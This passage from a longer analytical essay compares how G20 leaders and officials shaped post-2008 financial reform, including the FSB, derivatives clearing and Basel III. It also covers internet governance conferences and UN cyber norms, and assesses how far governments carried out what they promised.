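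The leaders sometimes strengthened even the recommendations they repeated. The table traces five subjects from the officials' report through the first two summits.

| Subject | Officials, April 2008 | Leaders, Washington, November 2008 | Leaders, London, April 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleges of supervisors | One for each of the largest global institutions by the end of 2008 | One for every major cross-border institution by 31 March 2009 | The remaining colleges by June 2009, with 28 already in place |
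| Liquidity of cross-border banks | "Examine the scope" for consistent approaches | Develop consistent approaches | Agree on a global framework by 2010 |
| Rating agencies | Revise their own codes, with authorities watching | Register | Register and submit to official oversight by the end of 2009 |
| Hedge funds | Better guidance for firms exposed to them | Private bodies to propose best practices | Funds or their managers to register and disclose their borrowing |
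| Derivatives | Industry to improve its paperwork and plan its infrastructure | Regulators to push for electronic trading of credit default swaps | Central clearing for credit derivatives, with an industry plan by autumn 2009 |

The row on colleges is evidence against the idea that leaders speed up reform. Officials had already set a date, and leaders set a later one, though it covered more institutions, then postponed it again in London. The row on liquidity is more favourable to leaders, because within a year an offer to examine the scope for something had become an instruction to agree on it by a fixed date.

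The table shows how far officials would go under their own names and how much further governments would go once their heads had signed. It cannot show who had an idea first, because officials presumably drafted much of the leaders' texts too.

### London turns the Forum into a Board

In April 2008 the Forum included Hong Kong and Singapore but not China, India or Brazil. In Washington the leaders wrote that the Forum "must expand urgently" to include more emerging economies. Less than five months later, on 2 April 2009, they replaced it with the FSB at their London meeting. The G20's *London Summit* (2009) statement gave membership to all the G20 countries, the Forum's existing members, Spain and the European Commission, which doubled the number of national jurisdictions from 12 to 24. In its founding press release, the Financial Stability Board (2009) described itself as the expanded Forum,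 re-established with a broader mandate, a chairperson, a steering committee and a plenary.

In the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009), the FSB's members took on new duties to apply international financial standards and to undergo periodic peer review, in which other members assess how well they have done so. Peer review is still an obligation of membership, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*. The FSB also had more authority over the specialist committees than the Forum did. In April 2008 the Forum had offered to "encourage" the committees to review their priorities jointly, whereas the 2009 declaration told the FSB to carry out those reviews itself. The FSB's decisions have never been legally binding, however.

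The London declaration also changed the approach to bank capital. In 2008 officials had suggested that national supervisors might add a simple measure of capital to the risk-weighted one if it suited national circumstances. The leaders called for a simple measure that would be comparable across countries, a step towards the leverage ratio later adopted in Basel III. They also decided not to raise the minimum capital requirement until the economy recovered, because doing so might have led banks to lend less in a recession. That was a choice between safety and growth, and elected leaders have a better claim to make it than a committee of supervisors.

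### The Pittsburgh promise on derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the fate of a company. In a credit default swap, one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named company defaults. Banks traded most derivatives "over the counter", meaning directly with the other party instead of on an exchange, and outsiders could not see who owed what to whom. AIG had sold enormous amounts of protection through credit default swaps, and its near-collapse threatened the banks that had bought that protection.

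The officials' report of April 2008 made three recommendations on this market, all addressed to the industry. They concerned paperwork, data and infrastructure, and none required clearing. The leaders took up central clearing in London, but only for credit derivatives. The finance ministers' *Declaration on Further Steps to Strengthen the Financial System* (G20, 2009), issued on 5 September, again mentioned clearing only for credit derivatives and gave no completion date.

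Three weeks later, in Pittsburgh, the leaders promised that all standardised over-the-counter contracts would be "cleared through central counterparties by end-2012 at the latest". A central counterparty, or clearing house, is a firm that stands between the two sides of a trade. The leaders also wanted these contracts to trade on exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate. Firms would have to report their over-the-counter contracts to trade repositories, databases that regulators can consult. Contracts that did not go through a clearing house would carry higher capital requirements, which gives banks a reason to use standard contracts where possible.

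This was a large extension, because most of the market was in interest-rate contracts rather than credit derivatives. The US Treasury had proposed much the same rule for the American market that spring, and the leaders turned it into a commitment with a deadline for all the main financial centres. Including all of them mattered because banks could otherwise have moved their trading to a centre without the rule.

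### How a clearing house reduces exposures

Suppose that, under separate contracts, Bank A owes Bank B 100 million, B owes Bank C 90 million, and C owes A 80 million. If A fails and pays nothing, B loses 100 million. B may then be unable to pay C, and C's other trading partners will start to wonder whether C can pay them.

Now suppose that all three contracts go through a clearing house. Each contract is split in two, so that A owes the clearing house 100 million and the clearing house owes B 100 million, and so on. Each bank then has a single account with the clearing house, which offsets what the bank owes against what others owe it:

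| Bank | Due to it (million) | Owes (million) | After clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 | Pays 20 |
| B | 100 | 90 | Receives 10 |
| C | 90 | 80 | Receives 10 |

If A fails now, the shortfall is 20 million. The clearing house covers it first from collateral that A had to post in advance, then from a fund that all its members pay into. B and C still receive their 10 million each.

The risk remains because everyone now depends on the clearing house. If it ran out of money, all its members would be in trouble at once, so the leaders in London wanted clearing houses to be effectively regulated.

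Clearing only some contracts can even increase a firm's exposure to its trading partners. Suppose A owes B 100 million on credit derivatives and B owes A 100 million on interest-rate swaps. The two debts cancel out. If only the credit derivatives move to a clearing house, A owes the clearing house 100 million and B still owes A 100 million directly. If B then fails, A loses that money and still has to pay its own debt. This is a good technical argument for extending the rule from credit derivatives to all standard contracts, although the full benefit depends on the same clearing house handling both kinds.

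The Pittsburgh promise was precise for a summit text. It had a deadline, and a regulator can check whether a given trade went through a clearing house. But the leaders did not define "standardised", so officials had to decide which contracts it covered. Even so, the reforms are now largely complete, according to the Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025).

### What officials could not have done alone

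The clearest example of what leaders added is the Forum's wider membership. Members of a small committee lose influence when they admit others, and the Forum's members had kept the large emerging economies out since its creation in 1999. The G20's finance ministers had been meeting for just as long and could have pressed for the change. Once heads of government told the Forum to expand, it did so in less than five months. The expansion may also have had a political effect. In Good Authority's interview *The G20 didn't help much during the financial crisis* (2015), Helleiner explained why China did not use the crisis to challenge the United States, and included American support for wider membership of the regulatory bodies among the decisions that Chinese leaders appreciated.

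Leaders could also promise new laws. A supervisor can tell a bank to hold more capital, but in most countries it took legislation to make hedge funds register or to force derivatives into clearing houses. This probably explains much of the difference between the officials' text and the leaders', since officials largely kept to what they could order or urge under existing powers. A president or prime minister can put a bill before parliament and use their political influence to support it, though parliament may still reject it.

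In theory, leaders can settle disputes between agencies, and officials seem to have seen a need for this. In April 2008 the Forum recommended that international committees set up a way to escalate unresolved issues to more senior people. Britain and the United States each had three agencies in the Forum, with different responsibilities and presumably different views. But the public texts do not show any leader overruling an agency. Central banks and accounting boards are often legally independent, and in London the leaders were careful to preserve the independence of the accounting standard-setters. If leaders settled any disputes, they did so in private, so this advantage is plausible but unproven.

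Officials already had plenty of deadlines of their own, but the leaders added public scrutiny of their progress. In Washington the leaders announced that they would meet again by the end of April 2009 to review what had happened, and in London they published a progress report on each of the 47 items, so officials needed something to report. The same pressure produced the next round of work. In early September the finance ministers told the FSB to bring detailed proposals on bankers' pay to the Pittsburgh summit. There the leaders declared the G20 "the premier forum for our international economic cooperation", and according to *Legacies of 2008* (2021) their summit quickly became the main body setting priorities for global financial reform.

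### Did the system work?

Drezner (2012), in *The Irony of Global Economic Governance*, argued that "the system worked". He mainly compares the 2008 crisis with the Great Depression. World industrial output fell faster at the start of the 2008 crisis than it had after the crash of 1929, but four years later it was 10 per cent higher than when the recession began, whereas four years after 1929 it was still a third below its earlier level. Trade recovered too. He also points to the policies behind the recovery, including deep cuts in interest rates, currency swaps between central banks and the G20's decision in 2009 to triple the IMF's resources to $750 billion.

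Drezner accepts that the leaders did not keep every promise. In Washington they pledged not to raise new trade barriers for a year, but 17 of the 20 members soon broke the pledge, with 47 measures between them. He replies that protectionist measures affected less than 0.8 per cent of world trade in the first year after the peak of the crisis.

Helleiner (2014), in *The Status Quo Crisis*, concluded that the G20's role had been exaggerated, although in 2008 and 2009 he had often said he expected the crisis to transform global finance. In his account, the most important international cooperation was the US Federal Reserve's lending to foreign central banks through currency swaps. In a swap, the Fed provides dollars in exchange for the other country's currency, and the foreign central bank can then lend the dollars to its own banks. These loans peaked at almost 600 billion dollars in late 2008,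 far more than the IMF lent during the crisis. The Fed had set up all of these swap lines before the G20 leaders first met.

He is also sceptical about the stimulus programmes and the IMF money. He argues that governments spent more because their own economies were collapsing and voters demanded action, and that much of this spending would have happened without a summit. Many poorer countries did not want to borrow from the IMF after their experience with it in the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998. He adds that financial standards stayed market-friendly and that the FSB had very limited capacity.

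Drezner's and Helleiner's accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Drezner's "system" includes central banks, the IMF and the World Trade Organization as well as the G20. Some of his best evidence, such as the swap agreements of October 2008, predates the Washington summit. That evidence supports the claim that international cooperation worked, but does little to show whether summits did. Drezner judges success by whether the world avoided another depression, while Helleiner judges it by whether governments built the new order that some leaders had called for. A reviewer of Drezner in Boston Review objected that if the ideas that helped to cause the crisis survived it, their survival is hardly a sign that the system worked.

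Helleiner has the better argument about the emergency itself, because the dates of the swap lines are not in dispute. His view of regulation needs more qualification. The comparison of texts supports the claim that leaders endorsed much of what officials had already planned, especially on bank supervision, but it also shows additions that the officials had not published, including hedge fund registration, the wider membership and the rule on clearing. These changes are real, but they still fit his point about market-friendly standards. The Pittsburgh rule changed how banks trade derivatives and who can see the trades, but it set no limit on how many derivatives a bank may hold.

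## What governments' internet conferences produced

G20 leaders could turn a promise about derivatives into law because their governments already licensed and inspected banks. Governments had no comparable authority over the internet. Companies and universities owned most of it, and engineers wrote its standards without seeking government approval. By the early 2000s many governments wanted more say, and they sought it through a United Nations summit, a treaty conference, a series of ministerial meetings held in different countries, and several UN expert groups.

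### The summit that created a forum

The first fight was over control of domain names. A computer that looks up a web address starts from a master list of endings such as .com and .fr. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, coordinates that list. Until 2016 it did so under a contract with the US government, which had to approve changes. Other governments disliked this because American officials could in principle refuse a change to another country's national domain.

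Heads of state and ministers met at the World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. According to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, governments in Geneva agreed on principles and areas for action, but not on who should pay for networks in poorer countries or who should govern the internet. They gave each question to a smaller group. The finance group's work led to a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund, which ended in 2009. The Working Group on Internet Governance proposed a forum where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners could talk, and left open what role governments should play in running the network.

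In Tunis, governments accepted the Internet Governance Forum and postponed the other questions. The forum can discuss any topic but has no power to make decisions, which is probably why everyone could accept it. Governments that wanted more control got a promise of "enhanced cooperation", a term nobody defined. Two later UN working groups tried to work out what it meant but, according to CircleID, produced only controversial reports.

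Control over the list of names eventually changed, but no summit arranged it. In 2014 the US government announced that it would give up its role and asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a replacement plan. Engineers, companies, governments and user groups wrote the plan, and the US let the contract lapse in October 2016. The 2013 revelations about American surveillance added to the pressure on the US government. Complaints at the World Summit and the Forum may have done so too, but it is hard to separate the two effects.

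The Forum has met every year since 2006, when it began in Athens, and more than 170 national, regional and youth versions have formed around it. Its effect is much harder to judge, because it issues no rules that anyone could implement or check, and any cooperation that began in informal conversations there would be difficult to trace.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly had to decide the future of the Internet Governance Forum. Nobody opposed making it permanent, but Russia and some governments from the Global South wanted to add a track in which governments would negotiate recommendations. The Forum's supporters thought this would destroy its character. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that many developing countries felt that governments and companies in the Global North were increasingly making decisions that affected them.

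The talks nearly failed. Line-by-line negotiation, open only to governments, began at the UN on 9 December, and two days later most of the 127 paragraphs were in brackets, which mark disputed wording. The two ambassadors leading the talks circulated a new version that would stand if nobody objected. Governments challenged 55 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. American technology organisations then wrote to the State Department asking it to keep backing the Forum. The president of the Assembly put together a compromise overnight, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 17 December. The United States listed its reservations but did not ask for a vote. *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*, by DENIC, the registry for German domain names, explains that a vote would have broken a practice of consensus dating from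 2003.

In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments made the Forum permanent and asked it to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". Both sides could accept that phrase because it leaves open whether the dialogue may negotiate anything. Governments also invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for the Forum by the end of the Assembly's session in September 2026. When the UN last renewed the Forum's mandate, in 2015, it did nothing about years of underfunding, according to *Destination India for Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*, a brief from the Indian defence institute IDSA.

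### A treaty that 55 countries refused

The wish for a bigger government role had meanwhile surfaced at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In December 2012, its members met in Dubai to update their binding treaty on how their networks connect, last revised in 1988, when few people outside universities used the internet. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* reports 1,275 proposals and delegates from 151 countries, including almost 70 ministers, deputy ministers and ambassadors.

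The disputed additions included an article on network security and another on spam, or unsolicited bulk messages. Supporters said these concerned telecommunications, not the internet. Opponents pointed to the treaty's definition of telecommunication, unchanged since 1988. As Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)* explains, it covers any transmission of writing, images or sounds by wire or radio, which is broad enough to include email. A government has to inspect messages to stop spam, so critics feared that governments would use the article to justify censorship.

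Two further disputes ended the search for consensus. One was over a resolution on internet governance that was not part of the treaty, and the other was over whether the treaty should give countries a right to access networks without discrimination. According to IP-Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote On Internet Governance Resolution* (2012), a vote on access halted the negotiations. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did. The 55 that did not included the United States, the EU's members, Japan, Australia, Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. The ITU's press release, *New global telecoms treaty agreed in Dubai* (2012), nevertheless called the result a new global treaty.

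The refusal to sign changed very little in practice. Countries that did not sign could keep to the 1988 rules, so two versions of the treaty now exist. Internet traffic did not split the same way, because networks exchange it under their own agreements with each other. The contested articles only committed states to "endeavour" to do things, so a signer could comply without doing anything. The critics' fears were probably exaggerated, since governments that censored the internet were already doing so without a treaty that permitted it. The Dubai conference produced binding law, but that law seems at most to have given some governments a text to cite.

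### Five conferences and no sixth

Britain tried a less formal approach. In 2011 its foreign secretary, William Hague, called for an international meeting on "rules of the road" for cyberspace, and a series of conferences known as the London Process began that year. IDSA presents the process as a response to Russia and China, which were promoting a model based on each state's sovereignty over its own networks. The conferences were mainly for ministers, though companies and campaigners also attended, and each had a different host.

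| Conference | What happened |
|---|---|
| London, 2011 | Five themes: economic growth, social benefits, safe access, international security and crime |
| Budapest, 2012 | European governments stressed human rights, and China's representative asked whether this was a human rights conference; Britain announced a £2 million centre to help countries build cyber security skills |
| Seoul, 2013 | 43 participants of ministerial rank; a sixth theme, capacity building; participants agreed on a text that the hosts had drafted beforehand |
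| The Hague, 2015 | 13 preparatory events and a budget of €15 million; 21 countries represented at ministerial level; a chairman's statement; launch of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise |
| New Delhi, 2017 | A focus on India's own digital projects; the hosts dropped a draft declaration and issued a chair's statement |

The last two conferences ended with chair's statements, which commit only the chair and so are weaker than Seoul's text. The series was already in trouble before New Delhi. Mexico, the original host, had pulled out, and in January 2017, ten months before the conference, IDSA called the process "moribund".

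The best evidence on what went wrong is the Internet Governance Forum's *Unpacking the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017), a transcript of a discussion among participants a few weeks after the New Delhi conference. One panellist said that a new government took over as host every two years with almost no overlap, so each had to learn the job from the beginning. The Dutch had about a year and a half's notice and tried to pass on what they learned, but India had much less time. The same panellist worried that the agenda had grown so broad that the series would become one more conference about everything to do with the internet. Another said the Indian government showed its draft declaration to only a few other governments, then dropped it, partly because they could not agree on what kind of document it should be.

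The speakers still expected a conference in 2019, but none took place. Their complaints explain why the series was weak better than why no government volunteered to host the next one. Probably none volunteered because none was obliged to. Unlike the G20, whose presidency rotates every year, the London Process had no rule for choosing the next host, so it could end without anyone deciding to end it. A sixth conference may also have seemed less necessary because the UN set up a rival working group on the same subject in late 2018. That group was open to every member state, and Russia and China, which had played only a small part in The Hague, were fully engaged in it.

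The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) continued after the conferences ended. It started with 42 members (29 countries, seven companies and six international organisations) and brings governments that need help with cyber security together with those who can provide it. MeriTalk's *White House Cuts Ties With GFCE Cyber Group* puts its recent membership at more than 60 organisations. The Forum's own web page *India will host fifth GCCS in 2017* links to an implementation plan for 2025 to 2027. Unlike the conferences, the Forum had a fixed base in the Netherlands and work to do between meetings.

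The Forum has passed the five-year test for durability but has had a mixed result on the change-of-government test. It still operates, but it is losing one of its most important members. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* reports that in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States, a founding member, to leave the Forum and 65 other organisations.

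Like the London Process, the AI summits began in Britain, move to a new host each time and have taken on a wider agenda. But the AI summits have come faster, governments have already planned more of them, and the AI safety institutes work alongside them.

### Eleven norms and no referee

The rules that Hague wanted came instead from a series of small UN committees. The UN has discussed the security of information technology since 1998, and from 2004 the General Assembly convened six successive Groups of Governmental Experts. Governments chose the officials in each group, who met in private and could report only by consensus. The fourth group, with 20 countries including the United States, Russia and China, agreed in 2015 on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave.

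Three of the norms are prohibitions. States should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. Under the other eight, states should take steps such as protecting their own infrastructure, answering requests for help, reporting software vulnerabilities and respecting human rights online. The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) singled out the norm on critical infrastructure as an important recommendation.

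At their Antalya summit that November, G20 leaders endorsed the experts' report and agreed that all states should abide by norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace. In December the General Assembly called on its members to be guided by the report.

In the same week as the Assembly's resolution, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A power grid is clearly critical infrastructure, but the norm is still difficult to apply. Someone has to establish who carried out the attack, and Russia denies such operations. Someone also has to show that the damage was intentional. A legal finding is needed too, because the norm covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", according to the wording reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained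 in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021). No body has the job of deciding any of these points. A router can reject a false route in a fraction of a second because the IETF's rule requires no interpretation, but even an honest and well-informed observer could be unable to tell whether a state had broken this norm.

In March 2021 all UN members accepted the eleven norms. Later that year a new UN Group of Governmental Experts added an explanation to each. Most of the evidence since then points to poor conduct by states. The Record's *Cyber norms serving their purpose despite ongoing attacks, says U.S. official* reported almost three years later that ransomware gangs with roots in Russia had become more profitable and more damaging while Russian police did little, and that other governments had accused China of systematic sabotage. Carnegie Endowment (2021) had already concluded that the international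 system lacked accountability and adequate safeguards for civilians.

Frequent violations do not prove that the norms have no effect, since states might have attacked more hospitals and power stations without them. The American official in The Record's article said the norms were serving their purpose, and they do give governments a basis for condemning an attack together. But their effect can't be measured with a comparison like the one between valid and invalid routes, because most operations are secret and nobody can count the ones that a government considered and called off.

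Governments' efforts are easier to observe when a norm calls for action, such as protecting their own infrastructure, because this requires ordinary laws and agencies. In *A UN Effect?*, Pawlak (2026) examined how the European Union carries out the norms and argued that agreement alone does not shape international security, and that what governments do with the norms afterwards matters. It is still hard to tell how much of Europe's legislation would exist without the norms, since European governments had plenty of their own reasons to protect their power grids.

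The norms count against the idea that low-profile officials do better than leaders. The expert groups were small, technical in name, and about as private as the Basel Committee. But Basel's supervisors enforce the rules they write, while few of the officials who drafted the norms had any authority over the military and intelligence services that carry out the operations the norms cover. Every state also has something to gain by keeping its own options open while others hold back, and Downs and colleagues expected agreements of that kind to stay shallow.

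In July 2025, after eleven sessions over several years, an open working group of all UN members agreed in its final report to create a permanent forum for the talks, called the Global Mechanism. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* describes the report as significantly watered down. The Mechanism takes over the eleven norms and works in five-year cycles, with a plenary meeting in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. It has two thematic groups, one on specific threats and one on helping countries build skills.

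The UN Global Mechanism has inherited the old disagreements. At the first organisational session, in March 2026, Russia and its allies insisted that all member states approve the leaders of the thematic groups by consensus, while many others were willing to let the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, appoint them. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that most delegations wanted to concentrate on carrying out existing commitments. Delegations still disagreed over a checklist of practical steps for applying the norms, the closest thing to a standard that anyone has proposed. At the first full session, in July, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

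States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* notes that a single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the excluded applicants run networks or study attacks on them, and governments know much less about both without their help.

EU Cyber Direct also sees a drawback in a permanent body, which has no deadline to reach agreement. The earlier working groups agreed largely because their mandates were about to run out. The review conference is meant to create some pressure, but it is four years away. The thematic groups meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, and anything they recommend will then go to a plenary where a single state can block it.

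## How far governments carried out financial reforms and summit promises

Bank supervisors grade one another's rules and publish the grades, and the Financial Stability Board reports to G20 governments on which of them have adopted which reforms. By contrast, no UN body can rule on whether a state has broken one of the eleven cyber norms. No official body judges whether governments keep their summit promises on other subjects, but academics have scored compliance for decades.

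### How supervisors grade one another

The Basel Committee has run its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme since 2012. The programme tracks how quickly members adopt each standard, using a public dashboard that shows whether a member has published a draft rule, published a final rule or brought the rule into force. It also assesses how closely each member's rules follow the standard. Supervisors from other countries compare the rules with the Basel text, estimate how much any departure matters, and award one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

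Results for the rule on large exposures are fairly typical. The rule caps what a bank may lend to one customer or group of connected customers, so that a single default cannot cause the bank to fail. Counting the European Union as one, 18 jurisdictions in the Financial Stability Board (FSB) have a published grade for this rule. The FSB's interim review of October 2025 lists 13 as compliant and five, including the EU, as largely compliant.

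The EU did worse on capital. In 2014 the assessors graded its capital rules materially non-compliant, partly because the rules exempted banks from holding capital against one kind of risk on derivatives with many corporate customers. The EU kept the exemption. A bad grade brings embarrassment but no penalty, so it works best on governments that care about their standing with other supervisors or have little to lose by changing their rules. Several countries did amend their rules during their assessments. The grades also cover only what the rules require, so a country with fully compliant rules can still have supervisors who enforce them weakly.

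The FSB's peer reviews are broader but less detailed. A thematic review compares all the members on one reform, while a country review looks at a few subjects in one member. For many reforms, though, the FSB relies on what governments report about themselves.

This system has its largest gaps on the most sensitive subjects. In 2011 the FSB issued its Key Attributes, twelve features that a country needs to close a failing financial firm without a taxpayer rescue. For banks, the FSB's regular monitoring leaves out seven of the twelve. The FSB has had a method for assessing full compliance by banks since 2016, but nobody had used it by October 2025.

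### The last part of Basel III

In 2025 South Africa, as G20 president, asked the FSB to examine how well it monitors reform. The FSB gave the job to its former chair, Randal Quarles, and a small group of senior officials from Saudi Arabia, Germany, Japan and the Bank for International Settlements. Quarles had also been the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021, so he had worked at one of the authorities whose record was in question. The group's interim report summarized what the FSB and the standard-setting committees had already published and included no new monitoring.

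Most members have adopted the Basel III rules of 2010, including the higher capital minimum and the leverage ratio, and the grades for them are mostly good, but many members finished long after the Committee's deadlines. In 2017 the Committee completed the package by adding an "output floor" and revising the rules for credit risk, operational risk (losses from fraud, lawsuits or failed systems), market risk (losses on securities and derivatives that a bank trades) and the risk that a derivatives partner becomes less creditworthy. Members were to have these changes in force by January 2023.

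The output floor deals with the abuse that the German loan data exposed under Basel II, when banks' own models understated their risks. A bank that uses models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the standard weights, and it may not use a figure below 72.5 per cent of that result. The bank in the earlier example had 40.5 billion in risk-weighted assets under the standard weights and 25.5 billion with a favourable model. The floor raises the lower figure to about 29.4 billion, which cancels roughly a quarter of the model's reduction. This bank would still have to meet the larger requirement set by the leverage ratio, but the floor could be the binding rule for a bank with riskier assets.

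By 30 September 2025, well over two years after the deadline, these were the main gaps:

| Jurisdiction | Status of the 2017 rules |
|---|---|
| United States | Not in force; a 2023 proposal failed and regulators had set no new timetable |
| United Kingdom | Not in force; due to start at the beginning of 2027, with market risk delayed |
| European Union | Market risk rules final but postponed |
| India | No steps on standard weights for credit risk; market risk in draft; no date for operational risk |
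| Australia, Argentina | No steps on market risk |
| Brazil | Market risk postponed |
| Mexico | No draft of the output floor or of the rules on credit risk models |
| Türkiye | Most of the package, including the output floor, in draft |

Only a few jurisdictions, including the United States, had yet to finalise their rules on credit risk, operational risk and the output floor. The record therefore looks good by a simple count of jurisdictions, but much worse when they are weighted by the size of their banks. The home authorities of the banks that trade most across borders have postponed the market risk rules.

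American regulators published their proposal in July 2023. The large banks campaigned against it, and the change of administration in January 2025 made a rewrite almost certain. Britain's regulator moved its start date to 2027, explaining that it wanted to see what the United States would do. EU officials gave a similar reason for postponing the market risk rules, since European banks compete with American ones for trading business. The central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee, Americans included, nevertheless unanimously reaffirmed in May 2025 that they expected to implement Basel III in full and as soon as possible.

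The rules already in force seem to have made a difference. The interim report credits them with helping to prevent a worse crisis in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and other American banks failed and Credit Suisse collapsed. That judgement rests on a review by the Basel Committee, which wrote the rules and may be less sceptical of them than an outside reviewer. The judgement is still plausible, because banks in most countries entered 2023 with far more capital than they had held in 2007, although investors would have demanded some of the increase anyway.

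### The promise on derivatives

The leaders at Pittsburgh set the end of 2012 as the deadline for sending standard derivatives through clearing houses. Almost every government missed it. Japan's first clearing requirement took effect in November 2012 and the American one in March 2013. The EU passed its law in 2012, but its first requirement took effect only in June 2016, three and a half years late.

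Most governments eventually carried out the derivatives reforms. By the late 2010s, nearly all of the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions required firms to report their trades, about three quarters had rules on central clearing, and a little more than half had rules on trading through electronic platforms. The interim report calls the reforms largely complete because the governments that haven't finished account for a small share of the world's trading. Weighting by market size makes progress look better for derivatives but worse for Basel III.

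A government can adopt a rule and get little benefit from it, as with trade reporting. Firms now send their data to the trade repositories, but the interim report found less progress in using that data than in central clearing.

There has been little follow-up on the clearing houses themselves, on which the whole market now depends. Quarles's group named three worries: whether trading could continue while the authorities took over a large clearing house, whether someone could challenge in court the order in which members bear the losses, and whether enough staff would be available to move customers' positions in time. The group found no source that reassured it about how far governments had prepared. Governments have carried out the promise that leaders followed most closely, but the safeguard it made necessary has mostly not been checked.

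### Where the record is good and where it is poor

Progress on the other reforms varied widely. The hedge fund promise made in London, for example, took until 2016, when every member with an active hedge fund market reported having a registration rule.

| Reform | Adoption by FSB members |
|---|---|
| Extra loss-absorbing funds at the largest global banks | All relevant members except Brazil |
| Registration of hedge funds or their managers | All with an active market (2016, self-reported) |
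| Revised capital rules for securitisation | All but Türkiye and the United States (2024) |
| Rules to stop money market funds from running out of cash | All but five, with a very small share of the market (2024) |
| Rules to give sellers of securitised loans a stake in their quality | All but six (2024) |
| Collecting data on short-term lending against securities | One complies fully, 14 partly and nine not at all |

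Loss-absorbing funds consist of shares and long-term debt that the authorities can wipe out or convert when a bank fails, so that its owners and lenders pay instead of taxpayers. The requirement to hold these funds applies to the 29 or 30 banks that the FSB and the Basel Committee list by name each year. A handful of authorities supervise these banks and can check the amount from the banks' accounts. The FSB estimated in 2023 that every listed bank subject to the final requirement met it.

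Lending against securities involves thousands of firms and produces enormous amounts of data. In a repo, for example, a borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back the next day. Governments blame computer systems and confidentiality laws for the delay. Several also told the FSB that they were reluctant to adopt the related limits on how much a firm can borrow against a given security before others did. Some judged that the limits were not worth the cost in a small domestic market, and they may be right.

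The slowest check was on whether failing banks could get cash. Even after the authorities take over a large bank and make it solvent again by imposing its losses on shareholders and bondholders, frightened depositors may still withdraw their money. The bank then needs a lender of last resort big enough to cover the withdrawals, in practice a central bank or finance ministry with legal authority to lend. The sixth Key Attribute covers this funding. IMF and World Bank assessors had noticed gaps in several members' arrangements as early as 2018. When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS, supported by emergency public lending that went beyond their existing legal powers.

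The FSB published a peer review of these backstops on 9 October 2026, eight years after the first warnings. According to the FSB's *Reports to the G20*, the review concluded that members have more to do before they can credibly close a large bank. *Q&A*, a Risk.net interview with the FSB's secretary general (Wood, 2026), lists China and the EU among the jurisdictions with a failing grade. Switzerland has proposed major reforms. Quarles's group welcomed them but thought it "far from ideal" that a country should need a crisis of its own before reforming.

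### Whether reform slowed because leaders looked away

Quarles concluded in October 2025 that governments had not achieved full, timely and consistent implementation, despite an active monitoring programme, and that delays in recent years formed a "concerning trend". The group's interim findings, included in the FSB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), were that governments had gone furthest with the reforms they agreed soon after the crisis and were more uneven on the later ones. The group estimated that Basel III will have taken nearly twenty years from its beginnings to full adoption.

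The obvious explanation is that presidents and prime ministers lost interest. They took up financial reform when voters were angry about bank rescues, and the G20's agenda has since spread to many other subjects. The interim report mentions as possible causes the time that had passed since the crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, which drew regulators to other work. The report was not meant to give a full explanation, which was left for later.

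The dates only partly support the idea that leaders' attention got reforms carried out. Governments missed the derivatives deadline in 2012, while leaders were still paying close attention, and many were late with the 2010 bank rules too. Leaders have also kept mentioning bank reform. Basel III appeared 27 times in G20 communiqués between 2009 and 2024, more than any other financial reform, usually with a call for prompt and consistent adoption. But a mention in a communiqué takes leaders almost no effort, and it is a poor substitute for a president willing to use political influence to pass a bill.

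Part of the apparent slowdown may arise because the later rules are newer. By 2025, governments had had fifteen years to carry out the 2010 rules and eight to carry out those of 2017. Some of the early reforms were also well behind schedule eight years after their adoption, so showing that governments have become slower would require comparing reforms at the same age. They probably have become slower on market risk, since the United States had no rule and no timetable almost three years after the deadline.

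The later reforms may also be harder. The 2010 rules made all banks hold more capital after a crisis in which almost everyone agreed that they had too little. The 2017 rules reduce the advantage that particular large banks get from their models. Those banks can say exactly what the change will cost them, while the benefit to everyone else is a somewhat smaller chance of a crisis at some unknown date. No government wants to go first if its banks will lose business to those of a country that waits, which explains the British and European delays better than inattention does. Leaders could in principle solve this by moving together, as they did on derivatives. But American leaders have their own reasons to wait, so more summit time would help only if it changed American policy.

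Changes in attention are hard to distinguish from changes in political opinion, because governments that worry less about bank failures also talk about them less. In 2026 the FSB consulted on principles for members reviewing their regulations to keep them "effective and efficient". Such a review would have been an unlikely priority in 2009, during the financial crisis.

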